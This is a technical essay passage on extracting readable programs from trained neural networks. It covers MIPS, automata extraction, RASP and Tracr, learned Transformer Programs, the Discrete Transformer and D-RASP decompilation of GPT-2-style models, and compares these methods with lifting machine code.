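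The resulting sizes often make sense. To output the number from k steps earlier, the smallest network needed k + 1 coordinates, one for each number it had to hold. Sixteen of the 62 tasks needed only one coordinate, and the most demanding task needed 81. The search also differs greatly from lifting, because a lifter must work with the binary it is given, whereas in these experiments MIPS trained its own networks for each task and chose the one that would be easiest to read.

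### Removing arbitrary choices from the weights

Even in a minimal network the weights look random. One reason is that many sets of weights compute the same function. If every number in the state were three times as large and the weights that read the state a third of their size, the output would not change. More generally, suppose f is linear, with `f(h, x) = Wh + Vx + b`, and the first step of g multiplies the state by a matrix U. For any invertible matrix A, the following replacements leave the network's behavior unchanged:

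`h → Ah`, `W → AWA⁻¹`, `V → AV`, `b → Ab`, `U → UA⁻¹`

Training ends up at an arbitrary choice of A. MIPS looks for a better one, then tidies up what remains, in five steps:

1. Whitening rescales the state so that its coordinates are uncorrelated and of similar size. This only makes the next step numerically stable.
2. The Jordan normal form of W makes each coordinate depend on itself alone as far as possible, and otherwise on itself and one neighbor. Pairs of coordinates that rotate into each other stay together.
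3. A Toeplitz transformation uses the freedom that is left to simplify V, through which the input enters.
4. De-biasing removes constants from f where g can make up for them.
5. Quantization rounds any weight within 0.01 of an integer to that integer.

Without these steps, the program for adding the last five numbers updates one of its variables with `b-c-d-e+x+480`, and its other updates look similar. With them, the program stores the newest number in `a`, moves the old contents of `a` to `b`, those of `b` to `c` and so on, and outputs `a+b+c+d+e`.

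### Bits, lattices and formulas

The state is still a list of real numbers, which MIPS next tries to convert to bits or integers. It records the state vectors that occur during training and analyzes how they are arranged. For the addition of two binary numbers, 10,000 vectors formed four tight clusters, which is what two bits would produce. The clusters don't show which one stands for 00 and which for 01, so MIPS tries every assignment and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. Two bits allow 24 assignments and three allow 40,320, but four would allow about 2 × 10¹³, which is too many to try.

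Integers appear as points on a regular lattice, stretched and shifted. Michaud and colleagues illustrate this with a state of one number that takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between neighbors are 1.5, 3.0 and 1.5, and their greatest common divisor is 1.5. The values are therefore

`{1.7, 3.2, 6.2, 7.7} = 1.5 × {1, 2, 4, 5} + 0.2`

and MIPS can replace the state by the integers 1, 2, 4 and 5. The integer 3 is missing because no example happened to produce it. The choice of zero is arbitrary, since 1.5 × {0, 1, 3, 4} + 1.7 gives the same values.

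With several coordinates, MIPS applies the same idea to the volumes of the boxes that the lattice vectors span. Real states are noisy, so the divisor is never exact. MIPS ignores remainders below a threshold, tries many thresholds, and keeps the lattice that gives the shortest description of the data.

Once the states are bits or integers, f and g are lookup tables, and MIPS looks for formulas that reproduce them. For bits, a correct formula always exists, because it can list every combination that gives 1. MIPS also tries formulas that depend only on how many of the bits are 1, and it keeps the shortest formula. For integers, it first tries a linear formula with rounded coefficients. If that fails, it searches all expressions of up to six symbols, built from operations such as addition, multiplication, remainder and absolute value. It then inserts the formulas into a Python template with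 a loop over the input.

For binary addition the loop amounts to this, where `c` and `d` are the next bits of the two numbers, starting from the lowest, and `^` is "exclusive or":

```
next_a = b ^ c ^ d
next_b = b + c + d > 1
a, b = next_a, next_b
output a
```

This is the method children learn for column addition, and `b` is the carry. MIPS did not label it as the carry, so a reader has to recognize what the variable is for, as with `param_1` in a decompiler's output. Michaud and colleagues rewrote the program in Dafny, a language for program proofs, and proved that it adds any two ten-bit numbers correctly. The proof covers the Python program's algorithm but does not show that the network matches the program extracted from it.

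Some of the programs are harder to recognize. The one for the sum of the last two numbers begins with `a = 0` and `b = 99` and updates them like this:

```
next_a = -b + x + 99
next_b = -x + 99
```

The variable `b` holds 99 minus the previous number. If the inputs are 4 and 7, `b` is 95 after the first step, and `a` becomes −95 + 7 + 99 = 11 after the second. The program is correct, but its variables still partly use the network's arbitrary encoding.

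### Where MIPS succeeded and failed

MIPS solved 32 of the 62 tasks, which meant producing a Python program with 100% accuracy. The published version of the paper names the part of MIPS that each task calls for, and from this list of Michaud and colleagues one can work out where the successes came from:

| Part of MIPS | Solved | Example of a success | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear formulas | 17 of 18 | Sum of the last seven numbers | Motion in a magnetic field |
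| Formulas for bits | 10 of 15 | Binary addition | Parity of the last four bits |
| Search through integer formulas | 5 of 27 | Cumulative sum modulo 3 | Cumulative sum modulo 4 |
| None expected to work | 0 of 2 | | Palindromes |

MIPS solved nearly all the linear tasks but failed on most nonlinear integer tasks. It recovered addition in base 2 but not in any base from 3 to 7. Imperfect training does not explain these failures, because Michaud and colleagues had dropped every task that their networks could not learn perfectly.

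Michaud and colleagues found two main causes of failure. In some networks the states were nearly on a lattice, but noise or nonlinearity put the wrong integer in a few entries of the lookup table. This happened when the task was to compute the difference between the absolute values of two successive numbers. A person could look at the table and guess the formula, but the search accepts only formulas that fit exactly. Other networks, such as those that had to report the most frequent number so far, stored information in continuous variables, so there were no bits or integers to find. The researchers suggest adding floating-point variables to the programs.

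The second failure matters more for the comparison with machine code. Engineers design a processor's registers to hold bits, so a lifter can rely on them doing so. MIPS depends on training having produced something discrete, which sometimes didn't happen even for these small, exactly defined tasks.

Michaud and colleagues also gave the tasks to GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest language model. It solved 30, but not 13 of those that MIPS solved. They acknowledge that this is weak evidence about which approach was better. GPT-4 Turbo was given one input list with its output list and allowed three attempts, while the networks behind MIPS processed at least 40 million training examples. Language models have also become far better at programming since January 2024. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) uses one to write Python code that reproduces the behavior of an attention head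 in a transformer, given a summary of that behavior.

### Queries to transformers

L* needs only a network's answers, so it can also be applied to a transformer. It is less clear how to define the cells, because a transformer has no state vector that it passes from one symbol to the next. Adriaensen and Maene use the vector from which the transformer computes its final output. One step of a recurrent network corresponds to one transition of the automaton, but a transformer computes the vector for a whole word at once. They therefore compare this computation to the function that maps a word directly to the state the automaton reaches after reading it.

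The method extracts Moore machines, which are finite automata whose states can carry any label instead of only "accept" or "reject". The transformers had one layer, four attention heads and a 16-dimensional residual stream, and were trained on sequences of length 32 and tested at length 100. For five of the seven languages, the transformers were at least 95% accurate on the last ten positions, and the method extracted the correct machine in all three runs, in a fraction of a second.

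The transformers failed to learn Parity, the language of words with an odd number of ones. They typically made their first mistake after about 17 symbols and did no better than guessing near position 100. Yet in two of three runs the method returned the correct machine for Parity, presumably because its walk through the cells looked only at short words, on which the transformer was still right. The made-up network above has the same weakness. The extracted machine describes what the transformer should have learned, so it would mislead anyone who took it for a description of the transformer.

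The method revealed more about training data. Many automata have a garbage state, from which no continuation can lead to acceptance, such as the state after `aa` in the earlier example. When Adriaensen and Maene trained the transformers only on accepted words, no training sequence entered this state. For the language of words containing only ones, the extracted machine was the correct automaton without its garbage state, and it matched the transformer on every test.

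They also show that a common measure can miss this error. In some studies the network predicts which symbols may come next, and a word counts as rejected at the first symbol the network predicts to be invalid. The score ignores everything the network does after that point, so a network can score 100% without learning the garbage state.

Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, train a recurrent network to imitate both a transformer's answers and its final vector, then use the method of Weiss and colleagues to extract an automaton from that network. With BERT, a widely used type of transformer, the automata agreed completely with the transformer on four of the seven Tomita grammars and 97% of the time on a fifth. On the other two, which the transformer had failed to learn, agreement was about 76%. For languages that the transformers learned poorly, the automata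 had around 30 states, though each language needs fewer than ten. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the transformers had memorized patterns instead of finding the rule.

Adriaensen and Maene object that the intermediate network is unnecessary and that the resulting automaton reflects that network's states rather than the transformer's. One reported result also looks odd. On Parity, the recurrent network matched the transformer only 50% of the time, but the automaton extracted from that network matched the transformer 99.6% of the time. Either the automaton described the recurrent network poorly, or one of the figures is wrong.

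*Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (da Silva and Yovine, November 2026) extended the method to nested brackets, which a finite automaton can handle only up to a fixed depth. It builds on an algorithm for recurrent networks that represents a balanced word as a tree. Each opening bracket has one branch for what it encloses and another that begins with its closing bracket. A version of L* for trees then learns a grammar. The older algorithm searched the recurrent network's internal state for counterexamples, whereas da Silva and Yovine draw random trees, so they need only the model's yes-or-no output. The first equivalence query for their transformer required about 74 trees.

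Da Silva and Yovine also noticed that the older algorithm never queries the network on unbalanced words and records them all as rejected. This is harmless if the network does reject them, as it did in all 24,228 cases they checked across 15 artificial test languages. They then tried a transformer that another researcher had trained to recognize balanced brackets. The original procedure stopped after 136 queries with the correct two-rule grammar for balanced brackets. When they let the algorithm query unbalanced words and use the answers, the transformer accepted 9,535 of 12,001 such words, some with too many opening brackets and others with too many closing ones. The automaton needed 53 states to describe the transformer's behavior.

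## Transformers built or constrained so that they convert into programs

Finite automata suit recurrent networks, but transformers process every position at once and so need a different kind of program. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) proposed a language for such programs, RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing). Researchers have since built compilers that turn RASP programs into transformer weights, and have trained transformers under constraints that let a tool convert the trained network into code.

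### Reversing a string in RASP

A RASP program starts from two sequences: `tokens`, the input symbols, and `indices`, their positions counted from zero. It builds further sequences of the same length with three kinds of operation:

- Elementwise operations compute a value at each position from the values already there. For the input "hey", `indices + 1` is [1, 2, 3].
- `select` compares every position with every other and produces a table of true and false entries, which determines where each position reads from.
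- `aggregate` does the reading. It averages the values at the selected positions, or copies the value if there is only one.

Two lines reverse a string:

```
flip    = select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==)
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

For "hey" the length is 3, so `length - indices - 1` is [2, 1, 0]. Each position therefore selects the one at the opposite end:

| Position | Looks for | h (0) | e (1) | y (2) | Output |
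|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | false | false | true | y |
| 1 | 1 | false | true | false | e |
| 2 | 0 | true | false | false | h |

RASP also has to compute `length`. It puts a 1 at position 0 and a 0 everywhere else, averages over all positions, and inverts the result. For an input of length 3, the average is 1/3, which inverts to 3.

Each `aggregate` corresponds to an attention head. The selected positions get equal, high scores and the others get strongly negative ones, so softmax spreads attention evenly over the selected positions. Elementwise operations correspond to MLP layers. Reversal needs one head to find the length and a later one to flip the string, so it fits into two layers of attention. RASP has no loops whose number of iterations depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

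Weiss and colleagues also trained transformers of the sizes that their programs required. The best one for reversal was 99.99% accurate, while transformers with one layer fewer averaged 23.1%. In the trained transformer, the head in the second layer matched `flip`, but the head in the first layer attended mostly to the last position, whereas the program averages over the whole string. For sorting, the RASP program needs two layers, but transformers with one layer did as well as those with two. They had apparently learned to count how often each symbol of the small alphabet occurred. Training may therefore find a different way to do a task from the one in the RASP program.

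### Compiling programs into weights

Weiss and colleagues worked out how many heads and layers a program needs, but not the weights. Tracr, a compiler from Google DeepMind, produces the weights as well. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, illustrate it with a program that computes, at each position, what fraction of the symbols so far are "x":

```
is_x       = (tokens == "x")
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
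frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

For "xacx" the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Tracr compiles such a program in six steps:

1. It turns the program into a graph with one node per operation.
2. It works out which values each node can take. There are finitely many, because the alphabet and the maximum length are fixed.
3. It translates each node separately. An elementwise operation becomes an MLP block, often a lookup table, and a `select` with its `aggregate` becomes an attention head.
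4. It assigns the blocks to layers, so that each comes after the blocks it depends on.
5. It gives every variable its own coordinates in the residual stream, which no other variable uses.
6. It writes out the weight matrices.

The compiled version of this example has a residual stream of 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one holds `is_x` and one holds `frac_prevs`. Two of its four layers do nothing, because the architecture must alternate between attention and MLP layers whether or not the program needs both.

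Compiled transformers are useful for testing interpretability tools because researchers already know the program each one implements, which they don't for an ordinary transformer. They can check a tool's explanation against that program, much as someone can test a decompiler on a binary they compiled themselves.

### A trained decompiler for Tracr

Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, tried to reverse Tracr's compilation. They generated about 533,000 random RASP programs of 5 to 12 lines, compiled each one into a transformer, and trained another transformer to produce the program from the weights. They adapted its design from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, changing the input from audio to weight matrices and the output from text to RASP.

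They report that the decompiler reproduced over 30% of programs exactly and that over 70% of its programs were functionally equivalent to the originals. These two figures come from different tests on 1,000 new programs. In one test, the decompiler predicted each piece of the program after being given the correct pieces before it. In the other, it had only its own earlier output to go on:

| Result | Given the correct beginning | On its own |
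|---|---|---|
| Identical to the original | About 30% | 26% |
| Compiles | 60% | 91% |
| Functionally equivalent | 41% | 73% |

The right-hand column is the relevant one, since someone decompiling an unknown network doesn't have the correct beginning. In one equivalent program, the decompiler confused "the absolute value of x" with "x if x is positive, otherwise 0". The mistake was harmless because x was a count and so never negative.

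The 73% may somewhat overstate the decompiler's ability, because random programs often behave alike. In a sample of 10,000, about 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program in the dataset on 1,000 test inputs. Still, the decompiler often recovered a correct program from the weights alone.

### Why compiled weights are easy

The result is weak evidence about trained networks. Tracr builds every transformer from the same library of hand-designed blocks, so a decompiler can learn to recognize those blocks. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, point out that most weights and activations in a Tracr transformer are zero and that none of its features are in superposition. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that such transformers often have more layers than they need and a much larger embedding dimension than real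 ones. Thurnherr and Riesen acknowledge that trained weights are dense and unstructured by comparison. Their decompiler has about a thousand times as many parameters as the transformers it can decompile.

Even a little training can change how a transformer compiled by Tracr stores information. Lindner and colleagues compressed compiled transformers into fewer dimensions by training a single matrix and freezing everything else. The training objective also favored keeping each layer's output the same. A compressed sorting model still reached almost perfect accuracy, but its layers' outputs differed noticeably from the original's. The original used a separate coordinate for each position a number could move to, whereas the compressed model seemed to store the position as one number. The compiler's labels therefore no longer described the model exactly. Lindner and colleagues conclude that passing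 tests on compiled transformers is a minimum requirement for an interpretability method.

Gupta and colleagues offer a more realistic test. They train a transformer to imitate the inner workings of a known program as well as its answers:

1. They assign each step of the program to a part of the transformer.
2. They run both on one input, but replace the value of one step, and the activations of the matching part, with those from another input.
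3. They penalize the transformer if its output then differs from the program's.
4. They also penalize it if swapping the activations of an unassigned part changes the output.

The collection has 86 such transformers, and their weights look much more like those produced by ordinary training. But each transformer performs only one task, which leaves too few features for superposition, one of the main reasons that language models are hard to read.

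### Transformer Programs

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, let training find the program but restrict it to transformers that have one. Their Transformer Programs obey these rules:

- The residual stream is a list of named variables. Most are categorical, which means they take one of a fixed number of values, and some are counts.
- Every module reads particular variables and writes its result to a new one, so nothing gets overwritten or mixed.
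- A categorical attention head has a table that pairs each value of one variable with a single value of another. It copies from the nearest position that matches, or from the start of the sequence if none does.
- A counting head adds up matches.
- An MLP layer is a lookup table, usually with two inputs.

One program completes sequences such as `a1b2b2a`, where the right answer is 1 because 1 followed the earlier `a`. The first of its two heads copies the previous symbol to each position, so the position of the `1` also holds an `a`. The second finds a position that holds the same letter as the final symbol and copies the number from that position. The program was right on every test example.

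Choices such as which variable to read are all-or-nothing, but ordinary training needs quantities it can adjust gradually. Friedman and colleagues therefore train probabilities over the options for each choice and use annealing, which means slowly lowering a temperature that divides the scores before softmax. With scores of 2 and 0, for example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 shrinks the second option's probability from 0.12 to about two billionths. At the end, they keep the most likely option for each choice and print the resulting network as a Python program that computes exactly the same function.

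They tested seven tasks from the RASP paper on sequences of at most 8 symbols, or 16 for brackets. Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025), in *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, later retrained the models and counted the lines of code. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, trained another set and counted an answer as correct only if every symbol in it was right. The table compares the three sets of models:

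| Task | Symbols correct, Friedman and colleagues | Lines of code, Lai-Dang and colleagues | Whole answers correct, Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a string | 99.8% | 859 | 99.8% |
| Count each symbol's occurrences | 100% | 199 | 100% |
| Count the symbols that are equally common | 98.4% | 586 | 97.5% |
| Sort | 99.8% | 945 | 100% |
| Rank symbols by frequency | 75.7% | 1,334 | 16.5% |
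| Check brackets of one type | 99.3% | 1,297 | 98.6% |
| Check brackets of two types | 99.1% | 1,316 | 95.8% |

A RASP program can reverse a string in two lines, while the learned program takes 859. The learned program is longer partly because its Python spells out every case of every table, but learned programs also work differently. Friedman and colleagues examined a sorting program of about 300 lines and found that it used a collection of rules of thumb. For example, one attention head attends to a 1 for early output positions and to a 4 for later ones, and the value it finds becomes more likely as the output at that position.

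The constraints also reduce performance. Standard transformers did better on most of the tasks, and in the hardest setting, with longer sequences and larger alphabets, the gap exceeded 50 percentage points. Friedman and colleagues mostly blame training, since they could write a perfect Transformer Program by hand for many of these tasks. Lee and colleagues show that an extracted program can be much less accurate than the model it came from. Partway through annealing, their model for adding numbers got 90.5% of whole answers right, but the program extracted at that point got only 14.2%. Until the temperature is very low, a head can blend several variables, and later layers may come to depend on the blend.

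Lai-Dang and colleagues changed the annealing and the attention heads, which raised the frequency-ranking score from 76.4% to 80.8% of symbols and cut the program to 894 lines. But in Lee and colleagues' models, the same changes lowered the average score from about 82% to 65%.

The constrained model outperformed a standard transformer on one practical task, labeling names of people, places and organizations in news sentences of up to 32 words. It scored 76.1 on F1, which penalizes both missed names and false alarms. The standard transformer scored 70.5, and giving each word its most common label scored 66.2. Both transformers were small, so this does not show that a large language model would perform as well with the constraints as without them.

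### The Discrete Transformer

Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, aim for shorter programs made of formulas. In their Discrete Transformer, each variable in the residual stream is a single real number. An attention head can only copy a number from one position to another. Tiny MLPs do all the arithmetic, and each normally takes two numbers and returns one. The model's output is a weighted sum of the variables. Annealing again forces each module to settle on particular inputs.

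The researchers then translate the modules one by one:

1. For each attention head, they test two hypotheses on recorded data. The head may always read from a fixed distance back, or it may pick the largest or smallest number among the last few.
2. For each MLP, they record inputs and outputs and run symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits the data.
3. They start from the variables with substantial weights in the output and work backward, substituting these descriptions until only the input remains.

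Some heads match neither hypothesis. On the benchmark, these turned out not to affect the answer.

One task is to output 1 if exactly one of the last two bits is 1. The extracted program, slightly tidied and with `prev` for the previous bit, computes:

```
v      = 3.57 * (prev - 0.41) * (x - 0.41) - 0.61
output = -0.56 * v + 0.17 * x + 0.17 * prev
```

Despite its arbitrary-looking constants, the expression multiplies out to almost exactly `x + prev - 2 * x * prev`, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they agree. The program for finding the larger of the last two numbers simplifies to `prev + ReLU(x - prev)`, the same method as in the three-neuron network for max.

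Most of the tasks come from the MIPS benchmark. With outputs rounded to whole numbers, the extracted programs scored 1.00 on 20 of 24 integer tasks, and MIPS had solved 21 of the same 24. The lowest accuracy was 0.02, on motion in a magnetic field. The Discrete Transformer also handled five tasks with continuous quantities, such as a moving average, which MIPS cannot represent.

The 24 tasks are an easier test than they look. They include only three of the 30 tasks that MIPS failed, partly because Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules their formulas cannot express. In tasks that require memory, their model also receives its own earlier outputs. To compute a running total, it only has to add the new number to its last answer, whereas a recurrent network must learn to store the total in its state vector.

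Program length depends heavily on the size of the network. For the sum of the last two numbers, the smallest networks gave 22-line programs, while a four-layer network gave one of 108 lines, mainly because several of its modules did the same job. Penalizing large output weights cut the program from another oversized network from 78 lines to 22.

Zhang and colleagues say that they trade expressive power for readability. In a small model, an MLP with two inputs could not learn the parity of the last three bits, although one with three inputs could. Tasks that combine information from many positions may need more layers as the input grows, and the experiments used sequences of only ten numbers. Unlike a printed Transformer Program, the extracted formulas are fitted to recorded data, so they could be wrong on other inputs.

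### Choosing the units in advance

These methods arguably avoid the hard part, which is finding the working units, because the researchers choose the units before training. Friedman and colleagues use named variables, and Zhang and colleagues use single numbers. Such choices affect which algorithm the model learns. When Zhang and colleagues removed the MLPs from their model for finding the larger of two numbers, it stopped using ReLU and learned an attention head that picks the maximum directly. A program extracted this way is evidence about the constrained network, but it provides little evidence of how an unconstrained one would do the same task. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) instead starts from transformers trained by standard methods.

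The objection is correct, but Friedman and colleagues wanted a model that people could read from the start, not an explanation of existing networks. If such a model performed well enough, it could replace an opaque one. Lee and colleagues show the benefit. Their program for counting occurrences had a perfect test score, yet for seven 4s in a row it answered 6 every time. The code showed that it had counted to seven correctly but had no label for "7", because no training example had included that label. They added examples with larger counts and retrained five models, which then all answered correctly on all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven symbols from an alphabet of six.

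Frequency ranking went less well. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the answer should be 4, 3, 1, but the program returned 4, 4, 1. Lee and colleagues traced the second 4 to a head that had correctly counted four 4s. Without that count, 3 scored slightly higher than 4, at 15.89 to 15.80. The count lowered the score for 3 by 8.58 and the score for 4 by only 1.45. This arithmetic explains the error, but not why those weights would make sense in a ranking method. The program has over 2,000 lines and 96 attention and MLP components, and Lee and colleagues did not recover its overall algorithm.

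This matters for the comparison with machine code because the program's size and the interactions between its parts were enough to make it hard to understand, even though every unit in it is known and has an exact meaning. A discrete variable also doesn't have to correspond to a human concept. In the program that labels names, one value of one variable covers the words "at", "In", "Saturday" and "match", and a reader still has to work out what they have in common.

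## Translating ordinarily trained transformers into programs

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extract programs from transformers that were not designed to be readable. They train small models of the same type as GPT-2 by standard methods and convert them in two steps. First they rewrite the whole network in D-RASP, a dialect of RASP, which preserves the network's behavior exactly under one assumption. Then they delete and simplify lines as long as the program still matches the network's answer on at least 90% of test inputs. The rewriting works much like lifting, but the simplification gives up exactness to make the program short enough to read.

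### The D-RASP language

In the original RASP, `select` marks each pair of positions as true or false. D-RASP uses scores and softmax instead, as a real transformer does. A program starts with two variables. At each position, `token` is a list with one entry for every symbol in the alphabet, with a 1 for the symbol at that position and 0 everywhere else. The variable `pos` records the position's number in the same way. Four operations build on these:

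- `select(q=u, k=v, op=A)` computes a score for every pair of positions. The score of position j for position i is `u(i)ᵀ A v(j)`, where A is a matrix.
- `aggregate(s=s1+s2, v=w)` adds up the scores from one or more selectors, applies softmax, and uses the resulting fractions to average the variable `w` over the current position and all earlier ones. Without a selector, it takes a plain average.
- `element_wise_op` applies some function at each position separately.
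- `project` multiplies a variable by a matrix to get a score for each possible output.

If `u` and `v` are both `token`, each contains a single 1, so the score is the entry of A in the row for the symbol at position i and the column for the symbol at position j. The matrix is then a lookup table.

### From attention matrices to selectors

Before the first layer, the residual stream at each position is the sum of two vectors, one for the symbol there and one for the position's number. Models of this type learn a separate vector for every position, which is known as absolute position encoding. If E is the matrix whose columns are the symbols' vectors, and P the matrix whose columns are the positions' vectors, then

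`x_i = E token(i) + P pos(i)`

An attention head scores position j for position i with the dot product of `W_Q x_i` and `W_K x_j`. This equals `x_iᵀ M x_j`, where `M = W_Qᵀ W_K`. Since `x_i` and `x_j` are both sums of two parts, multiplying out gives four terms, and each term is a selector:

| Selector | What its matrix scores |
|---|---|
| `select(q=token, k=token, op=Eᵀ M E)` | The symbol at i against the symbol at j |
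| `select(q=token, k=pos, op=Eᵀ M P)` | The symbol at i against the number j |
| `select(q=pos, k=token, op=Pᵀ M E)` | The number i against the symbol at j |
| `select(q=pos, k=pos, op=Pᵀ M P)` | The number i against the number j |

The four selectors add up to exactly the score that the head computes.

A made-up head shows why this helps. Suppose the alphabet is `a` and `b`, the stream has two dimensions, the vector for `a` is (0.6, 0.8) and the vector for `b` is (−0.8, 0.6). Let M have the rows (−2.88, −0.84) and (−0.84, 2.88). None of these numbers means much on its own, but `Eᵀ M E` is easy to read:

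| | `a` at position j | `b` at position j |
|---|---|---|
| `a` at position i | 0 | 3 |
| `b` at position i | 3 | 0 |

Each symbol attends to the other one. Under this selector alone, a position with an `a` gives each `b` about 20 times the weight it gives each `a`, because e³ is about 20.

Rotating the stream would change E and M but not this table. The arbitrary axes cancel out because both ends of the product are symbols or positions, which have a known meaning. MIPS, by contrast, had to search for a good set of axes in the network's state.

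The head next averages its value vectors. Multiplying by a matrix and then averaging gives the same result as averaging first, so the head's output is

`W_O W_V E (average of token) + W_O W_V P (average of pos)`

where both averages use the attention fractions. Each average is one `aggregate` line. The MLP becomes an `element_wise_op` that takes all the variables so far as inputs.

After the first layer, the stream is again a sum of fixed matrices multiplied by variables, so the next layer expands in the same way. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues prove by induction that this works for any number of layers and that the `project` lines at the end add up to the network's original output scores. The meaning of the program follows from the meanings of its lines, as the meaning of a machine-code sequence follows from those of its instructions.

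### Layer normalization

This derivation leaves out layer normalization, which GPT-2 applies to the stream before each attention or MLP layer reads it. It computes

`γ (x − mean) / √(variance + ε) + β`

The mean and variance are taken over the entries of x, ε is a tiny constant, and γ and β are parameters. Subtracting the mean does not break the expansion into four selectors, but dividing by a number that depends on x does, because the normalized sum of two vectors is then not the sum of the two normalized vectors.

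To avoid this problem, the theorem assumes that replacing `γ / √(variance + ε)` with a constant would not change what the network does. Layer normalization is then a linear map plus a constant, which can be merged into the neighboring matrices. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable partly because other researchers have fine-tuned language models to work this way with little loss of performance.

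However, trained networks satisfy the assumption only approximately. In the experiments, the researchers fit the constants by training and accept them if the altered network agrees with the original on at least 90% of inputs. The translation is therefore exact only for the altered network. A lifter would be incorrect if it replaced an awkward instruction with a simpler one that usually gave the same result, so the method resembles lifting less closely in practice than in the theorem.

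### Why the program grows exponentially

For one layer with one head, the translated program has 13 lines. It grows quickly with depth, because each head needs a selector for every pair of existing variables and also produces a new averaged version of every variable. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues also split each MLP into separate functions with one input each, which doubles the number of variables again. With four heads per layer, the number of variables rises tenfold at each layer, and the number of selectors about a hundredfold. Their formula for the size of the program gives these totals:

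| Layers of four heads | Variables | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 56 |
| 2 | 200 | 2,016 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 165,616 |
| 4 | 20,000 | 16,201,616 |

The smallest version of GPT-2 has 12 layers of 12 heads. By the same formula, its program would have about 6 × 10³² lines.

Lifted machine code is long too, but its length grows only in proportion to the number of instructions, because each instruction can read earlier results from registers or memory. Translating a transformer in the same way, with one statement for each tensor operation and the residual stream as a variable, would give a short, exact program that does not need the assumption about layer normalization. But the program's main variable would be a vector of up to 256 numbers, none of which is meaningful individually.

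D-RASP traces every contribution back to symbols and positions, so the reader can tell what each variable contains, but the program needs one line for every route through the network. Symbolic execution has a similar problem when it writes a result entirely in terms of the program's inputs.

Earlier translations of transformers into logic generally produced one formula for each coordinate of the residual stream. These formulas have no clear meaning, and a wider network has more of them. The length of a D-RASP program does not depend on the width of the stream. For example, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues extracted essentially the same program from a 16-dimensional model that finds the more common of two bits and a 256-dimensional model that finds the most common letter.

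MLP outputs are the one type of variable that the exact translation leaves unreadable. Each is still a vector in the network's own coordinates, and it becomes readable only if the second step finds a simple description of it.

### Pruning by intervention

A connection in the network matters only if cutting it changes the answer. To cut a connection, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues replace whatever passes through it with a constant, so that it no longer carries any information about the input. They train these constants to do as little damage as possible, together with a gate for each connection that learns whether to keep it. The training minimizes

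`D + λ × (expected number of connections kept)`

where D measures how far the pruned network's output probabilities are from the original's. A larger λ gives a shorter but less accurate program.

The method avoids writing out 16 million lines by pruning in stages. It first cuts connections between whole components, such as the one from an attention head to a later MLP. Each connection may stand for thousands of lines. It then expands the remaining connections into separate paths and prunes again, and finally does the same for the individual selectors.

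The researchers try many values of λ and keep the shortest program whose match accuracy is at least 90%, a threshold they say they chose by common sense. An input counts as a match only if the program and the network agree at every position scored during training. If a program copies a string of 100 numbers and gets one wrong where the network was right, the whole string counts as a mismatch.

A network has more than one possible program. *Decompiling Transformers*, an interactive collection of the results, lets readers move between longer and shorter programs for the same model.

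Tools for machine code also delete lines after lifting, but only those that cannot affect the result on any input. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues also delete lines that affect some results, as long as the total damage stays within the limit.

### Replacing learned matrices with primitives

The lines that remain still contain learned matrices and functions. The method tries to swap each of them for a primitive from a library that the researchers wrote by hand. For selectors, the library includes these matrices:

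- `k == q` gives a high score if the two symbols or positions are the same.
- `k == q-1` gives a high score to the position just before the current one.
- `k == BOS` gives a high score to the marker at the start of the input.

The high score is 10,000, so after softmax nearly all the attention goes to the matches. The method accepts a primitive matrix if match accuracy stays above 95% of its value after pruning. If no primitive matrix passes this test, the method pushes the learned matrix toward whole numbers, with as many zeros as possible.

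The library for MLPs contains functions such as "leave the input unchanged" and "put a 1 at the largest entry and 0 elsewhere". For each candidate, the method finds the linear map that best turns the function's output into the MLP's output, then tests whether the network still gives the same answers. If no function fits, a person has to examine sample inputs and outputs to work out what the MLP does.

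In the published programs, primitives replaced 34% of `select` operations, 30% of `project` operations and 19% of MLP operations. To understand the rest, the reader has to interpret a learned table or function. For example, a five-line program for sorting numbers depends on a learned table with a row and a column for each of 150 numbers, or more than 20,000 entries. The researchers say the table favors numbers slightly larger than the current one, but this is their interpretation of a picture and not part of the code.

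Match accuracy averaged 93% across all the decompiled models after the first stage of pruning and 95% at the end. In two of the published programs, the replacements lowered match accuracy below the threshold, to 80% and 86%. For each of those two tasks, a program from another network stayed above 90%.

### Which models the method could translate

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues tested the method on 11 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, and 17 formal languages, for which the model has to predict which symbols may come next. The models had one, two or four layers and up to four heads per layer. They trained on inputs of at most 50 symbols, and the researchers then tested them on inputs of up to 150. A model counted as generalizing if it got at least 90% of inputs right at lengths from 101 to 150. For each task, the researchers tried many training settings and kept the model that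 generalized best:

| | Algorithmic tasks | Formal languages |
|---|---|---|
| Best model generalized | 8 | 14 |
| Of these, translated into a program | 8 | 9 |
| Best model did not generalize | 3 | 3 |
| Of these, translated into a program | 0 | 0 |

The three algorithmic tasks without a generalizing model were binary addition, parity and copying a string with repeated symbols. The addition model got only half of the inputs right even at the training lengths.

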